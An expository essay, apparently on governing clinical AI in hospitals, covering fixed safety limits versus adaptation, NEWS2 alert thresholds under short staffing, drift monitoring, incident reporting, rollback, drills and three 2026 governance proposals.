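Dekker (2003) argues in *Failure to adapt or adaptations that fail* that departures from procedure may be just as common before safe outcomes as before accidents. If nurses skip a step on 60% of all shifts, investigators will find that they skipped it before about 60% of accidents, even if the step makes no difference to safety. Accident reports can therefore seem to favour enforcement even where it would not improve safety. A study for an aircraft manufacturer, for example, named pilots' departures from basic procedure as a primary factor in almost 100 accidents, but that count alone cannot show whether the departures made accidents more likely. Skipping a step may still be harmful, and a hospital would have to study ordinary shifts as well as accidents to find out.

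### Four assumptions behind fixed limits

A hospital that relies on fixed limits is assuming four things:

1. People can name the dangerous conditions beforehand.
2. The system can detect those conditions.
3. Stopping is safer than continuing.
4. Staff will not work around the limit.

A hospital cannot always see the dangers it has to set limits for. Lipskiy and Flowerday (2026), in *Healthcare AI as Critical Digital Health Infrastructure*, describe a study of software that looked for pneumonia on chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia was present in 34% of cases at one system and about 1% at the other two, and the software partly learned to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from. Its AUC was 0.931 at the two systems that supplied its training data, where ranking X-rays only by how common pneumonia was at their hospital gave 0.861. At the third system, the software's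 AUC was 0.815. Staff at the training hospitals would have had little reason to set a limit, because the software appeared to work well there.

Testing at a third site exposed the problem, so outside tests can reveal unknown dangers that limits can then cover. An incomplete list of limits can also be useful. For example, a rule that sends patients with very slow breathing to a nurse protects those patients even if it misses other dangers.

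Detection is partly a technical problem. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, describes an automotive system called SMIRK that checks for inputs outside its expected range and can keep unreliable outputs from directly affecting its actions. Such a monitor would still miss the bleeding patient on beta-blockers. Defenders of fixed limits can reply that software can detect many dangers without estimating whether an input is outside the expected range, by reading a date of birth or counting the minutes since the last observation.

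Dekker describes a case in which following a rule may have done harm, the 1998 crash of an airliner near Halifax, Nova Scotia. After smoke appeared in the cockpit, the co-pilot suggested descending rapidly and starting to dump fuel early. The captain insisted on working through the checklists first. All 229 people on board died, though the crew could not have known whether a faster descent would work. Dekker calls this a double bind, because people can cause harm either by following a rule that no longer fits or by departing from it without knowing enough. Stricter enforcement reduces ill-informed departures but makes people more likely to follow a rule that no longer fits.

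The best defence of fixed limits in clinical AI is that they restrict the software and leave the clinician free to adapt. This defence works only if a clinician is available and the limit specifies a safe state, as with the noradrenaline pump.

Staff work around limits, sometimes for good reasons. Concentrated potassium chloride can kill a patient if injected quickly, so safety guidance in Japan called for hospitals to remove it from ordinary wards. *Resilient health care performance in the real world* (Braithwaite, Churruca and colleagues, 2024) describes a survey in which 170 of 400 hospitals still kept it in patient care areas. Doctors explained that some patients with dangerously low potassium cannot tolerate much fluid, and that fetching the drug from the pharmacy takes time these patients may not have. A later safety alert called for syringes that connect only to infusion bags or bottles,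 which forces staff to dilute the drug. Some staff apparently responded by drawing the concentrate from one syringe into another.

The stricter limit therefore created a new risk. It may still have saved lives, since many hospitals switched to syringes that prevent a rapid injection. Without a count of patients saved and harmed, it is unclear who was right, but the case suggests that a limit should include a fast, legitimate way to make exceptions for patients it does not suit.

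### A hospital raises its alert threshold in winter

Hospitals often adjust alert thresholds. *Exploring modifications to rapid response systems in Norwegian hospital units* (Ohlsen, Hartveit and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 52 staff from nine units about their use of NEWS2, the current version of the NEWS score. National guidance discourages changing its thresholds, but two units had raised the score at which nurses called a doctor, for instance from 5 to 7. All nine accepted some high scores without escalating. The units decided on the changes themselves, mostly in reaction to a problem. The interviews cannot show whether the changes helped or harmed patients.

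Data from a large Birmingham hospital can be used to estimate the effect of such a change. *Evaluation of NEWS2 response thresholds in a retrospective observational study* (Pankhurst, Sapey and colleagues, 2022) compared each patient's first NEWS2 score of the day with deaths and unplanned moves to intensive care in the next 24 hours. It excluded patients with a decision against resuscitation. English guidance recommends an urgent review at a score of 5 or more. That threshold flagged 268 of the 580 patients who died or needed intensive care, whereas a threshold of 7 flagged 153.

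Suppose a 400-bed hospital has Birmingham's rates. Its response team can normally check every patient flagged by the first score of the day. In January, staff illness limits the team to 12 checks a day, which it makes in order of arrival. The last two columns count the patients whom the team checks within 24 hours before they die or move to intensive care.

| Threshold | Alerts per day | Reached per month, January | Reached per month, normal staffing |
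|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 21 | 7 | 12 |
| 6 | 11 | 10 | 10 |
| 7 | 6 | 7 | 7 |

In January, raising the threshold to 6 is a sound adaptation because the team stops spending scarce time on lower-risk patients while sicker ones wait. Raising it to 7 gains nothing and leaves half the team's time unused. Once staffing recovers, keeping the threshold at 6 means the team reaches about two fewer patients a month than it could, and keeping it at 7 means about five fewer.

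These averages leave out bad days, when even a threshold of 6 would produce more than 12 alerts. A patient who scores 4 in the morning may score 8 by the afternoon, and a check does not always save the patient. If the team could check the patients with the highest scores first, it could leave the threshold at 5 and do about as well as at 6, but it would have to keep sorting a longer list.

A permanent threshold of 6 might also be defensible. At normal staffing, using 5 instead of 6 takes about 126 extra checks to reach one more patient. Pankhurst and colleagues assume each check takes an hour, and suggest that the current recommendations need re-evaluation. The higher threshold would be creep of the marginal boundary if it remained in June without anyone having decided to keep it.

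### Records that distinguish adaptation from creep

Creep is easy to miss because a higher threshold rarely causes visible harm. Suppose the hospital keeps its threshold at 6 after staffing recovers, and an earlier check would have saved one in ten of the patients who no longer get one. The change then causes one preventable death or intensive care admission about every four months. There is roughly an even chance that three months will pass without one, so a manager can learn very little from a quiet quarter.

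Scott Snook describes practical drift as the "slow, steady uncoupling of local practice from written procedures" (quoted in Leemann, 2011, *Practical drift and writing safety rules*). He coined the term while studying how American fighter jets mistakenly shot down two US Army helicopters. Dekker lists four conditions that help departures from the rules become normal, and a hospital can keep a record to check for each.

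| Condition | How it might look on a ward | Useful record |
|---|---|---|
| The rule suits the worst case and seems excessive on most days | Nurses call a score of 5 a nuisance | How many patients who scored 5 needed treatment |
| People pursue a goal that is easy to measure | Managers praise the fall in alerts | Patients who deteriorated without an alert, shown beside the alert count |
| Past success counts as proof of safety | "Nothing went wrong last month" | The number of harmful events expected in a month, and the number found |
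| The departure becomes routine | New nurses learn that the threshold is 6 | How often managers have renewed the change |

The software should also keep recording, without alerting staff, which patients the old threshold would have flagged. Otherwise the hospital loses track of the patients it needs to study. The record should include the team's capacity, because a threshold of 6 is justified when the team can do 12 checks a day but not when it can do 22.

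### An outer limit and an adjustable inner limit

Dekker describes a compromise from aviation called controlled shedding, in which an airline decides in advance which tasks pilots should drop first when they are overloaded. A hospital can do the same with alerts by setting one limit that nobody may change during a shift and another that a named person may move.

| Part | Invented example |
|---|---|
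| Hard outer limit | A score of 7 or more always alerts the response team, and the software has no setting to change this |
| Adjustable inner limit | The threshold is normally 5 and can rise to 6 |
| Named person | The medical director on call, who records how many checks the team can make |
| Expiry date | The threshold returns to 5 after seven days unless she renews the change |
| Review | A doctor from outside the team reads the records of patients who scored 5, had no alert and then deteriorated |

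The expiry date matters most because it restores the normal threshold by default. Without it, someone has to remember to restore the threshold, and the people who would remember benefit from the lighter workload. The software should warn the director two days ahead, so that the old threshold does not return unannounced on another short-staffed night.

This arrangement can still fail. The outer limit is also a judgement, so it needs its own, slower review. A busy director may also renew the temporary change every Monday without looking at the figures, which would make it permanent without anyone deciding that it should be. To prevent this, the hospital could require its board, after a third renewal, either to pay for more staff or to openly adopt 6 as the permanent threshold.

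Hospitals can instead leave the threshold alone and change the response, as the Norwegian guidance encourages. *Real-world implementation of the National Early Warning Score-2* notes that hospitals may let senior ward nurses stand down an alert, for instance when the patient already has a treatment plan. Nurses can also call for help when a patient worries them but scores below 5. This approach keeps each alert on record, so managers can see how much need the staff could not meet. However, it takes nurses' time and depends on the judgement of people who may be overloaded.

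### Drift monitoring and incident reports

Even if the threshold stays the same, the model's performance can drift as patients, laboratory tests or the software itself change. *AI Safety in Health Systems* (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026), a white paper from the US Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy, recommends that before a tool goes live, hospitals set thresholds for drift, errors and safety events and decide what will happen if the tool crosses them.

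Drift can take a long time to detect. Suppose 20% of flagged patients usually deteriorate and the true figure falls to 15%. After 250 alerts, a hospital would have only about a 50% chance of distinguishing the fall from random variation, and a small hospital with two alerts a day would need four months to collect that many. Pooling data across hospitals speeds detection. The American College of Radiology automatically collects results on certain AI tools from participating hospitals, and Joyce and colleagues report that it can identify trends sooner than a single hospital could.

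More data also means more work for the people who maintain the limits. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) discusses safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. They are hard to update continuously because live systems produce more evidence than people can readily check, and developers lack common standards for revising the argument.

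Incident reports can reveal problems that don't show up in performance figures, but only if staff connect an event with the software. Duke Health, a health system in North Carolina, has added an AI flag to its ordinary safety reports, and a clinician who understands AI helps review flagged events. Raj Ratwani of MedStar Health, whose hospitals use a similar mechanism, called this approach "a weak solution" in Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* (2026). He said staff may blame something else, and cited simulations in which 75% of physicians missed an error in an AI-drafted reply to a patient.

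Good care can also hide the software's errors. Epic's first sepsis model missed 1,709 hospital stays with sepsis in the Michigan test, but patients in 1,030 of them still got antibiotics in time, according to Lipskiy and Flowerday. Few people would file a report about a patient who got the right treatment. A hospital therefore needs to read a random sample of records as well as the reports staff choose to make.

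### Suspension, rollback and drills without the AI

When monitoring reveals a serious problem, the hospital can suspend the software or roll it back to an earlier version. Lipskiy and Flowerday want hospitals to define the conditions for both in advance. Rollback is quick if a recent update caused the fault, but it will not help if the patients have changed, because the old version would be used on the same patients. Joyce and colleagues add that every tool needs a substitute workflow for when it is offline.

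More people should be able to stop a system than restart it. If a nurse in charge stops a sepsis model by mistake, staff have some hours of manual work, but restarting it too early may expose every patient to the fault again. Before a restart, the tool's clinical owner should have to confirm that someone has found the cause.

Drills show whether the substitute workflow is realistic. Before a new American children's hospital opened, a team ran 24 simulations with its staff and found 37 hidden safety threats involving equipment, drugs, staffing and other resources. Braithwaite and colleagues describe this work and a Belgian experiment on keyhole surgery. In the experiment, people trained with standard instruments performed about as well after switching to a surgical robot, but those trained on the robot did not perform as well after switching to standard instruments. If the same is true of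 clinical AI, nurses who have only worked with an early-warning model need drills without it more than colleagues who worked on the ward before it was introduced. Drills also provide new figures for setting the limits, such as how many patients a team can check by hand in a night.

### Three proposals from 2026

The Duke-Margolis white paper is the most practical of three broad proposals published in 2026. Joyce and colleagues want each hospital to keep a searchable list of its AI tools, name the people accountable for each one, and reassign that duty when those people change jobs. A team separate from the one deploying a tool would oversee it, and changes to the tool could prompt a new review. This is close to the assurance view, with regular reviews to keep the limits current. The recommendations draw on an expert workshop and conversations with health systems. A co-author directs the AI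 governance programme at Duke Health, which already uses some of the recommendations, but the paper does not report any effect on patients.

In July the US National Academy of Medicine (NAM) published *Patient Safety in the Era of AI*, a commentary by Adams, Austad and colleagues that is much closer to resilience engineering. It describes safety as "a capacity to be continuously generated" and proposes five conditions for safe care. One, adaptive capacity, covers the staff, technology, data and money that a health system needs to respond to new threats. Another is automatic, standardised measurement of safety. Adams and colleagues also hope to rely less on human intervention and more on AI agents, while acknowledging that agents tie the parts of a health system more closely together. Cook and Rasmussen's work on tightly coupled hospitals is a reason to be wary of that plan. The conditions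 are still a draft, and NAM has not yet published its priority actions or a roadmap, so there is nothing specific to test.

Lipskiy and Flowerday borrow from public health, where agencies watch for outbreaks that no single hospital would recognise. Their preparedness framework has three stages: independent testing at several sites before launch, shared monitoring with preset thresholds for pausing a tool, and a joint response when the same fault appears at many hospitals. This would suit a product as widely used as Epic's sepsis model. The framework is based on two past cases, and Lipskiy and Flowerday acknowledge that the institutions they propose "have not yet been operationally tested". As a first step, they suggest a pilot in which five to ten varied health systems would share performance data and incident reports on a few high-impact tools.
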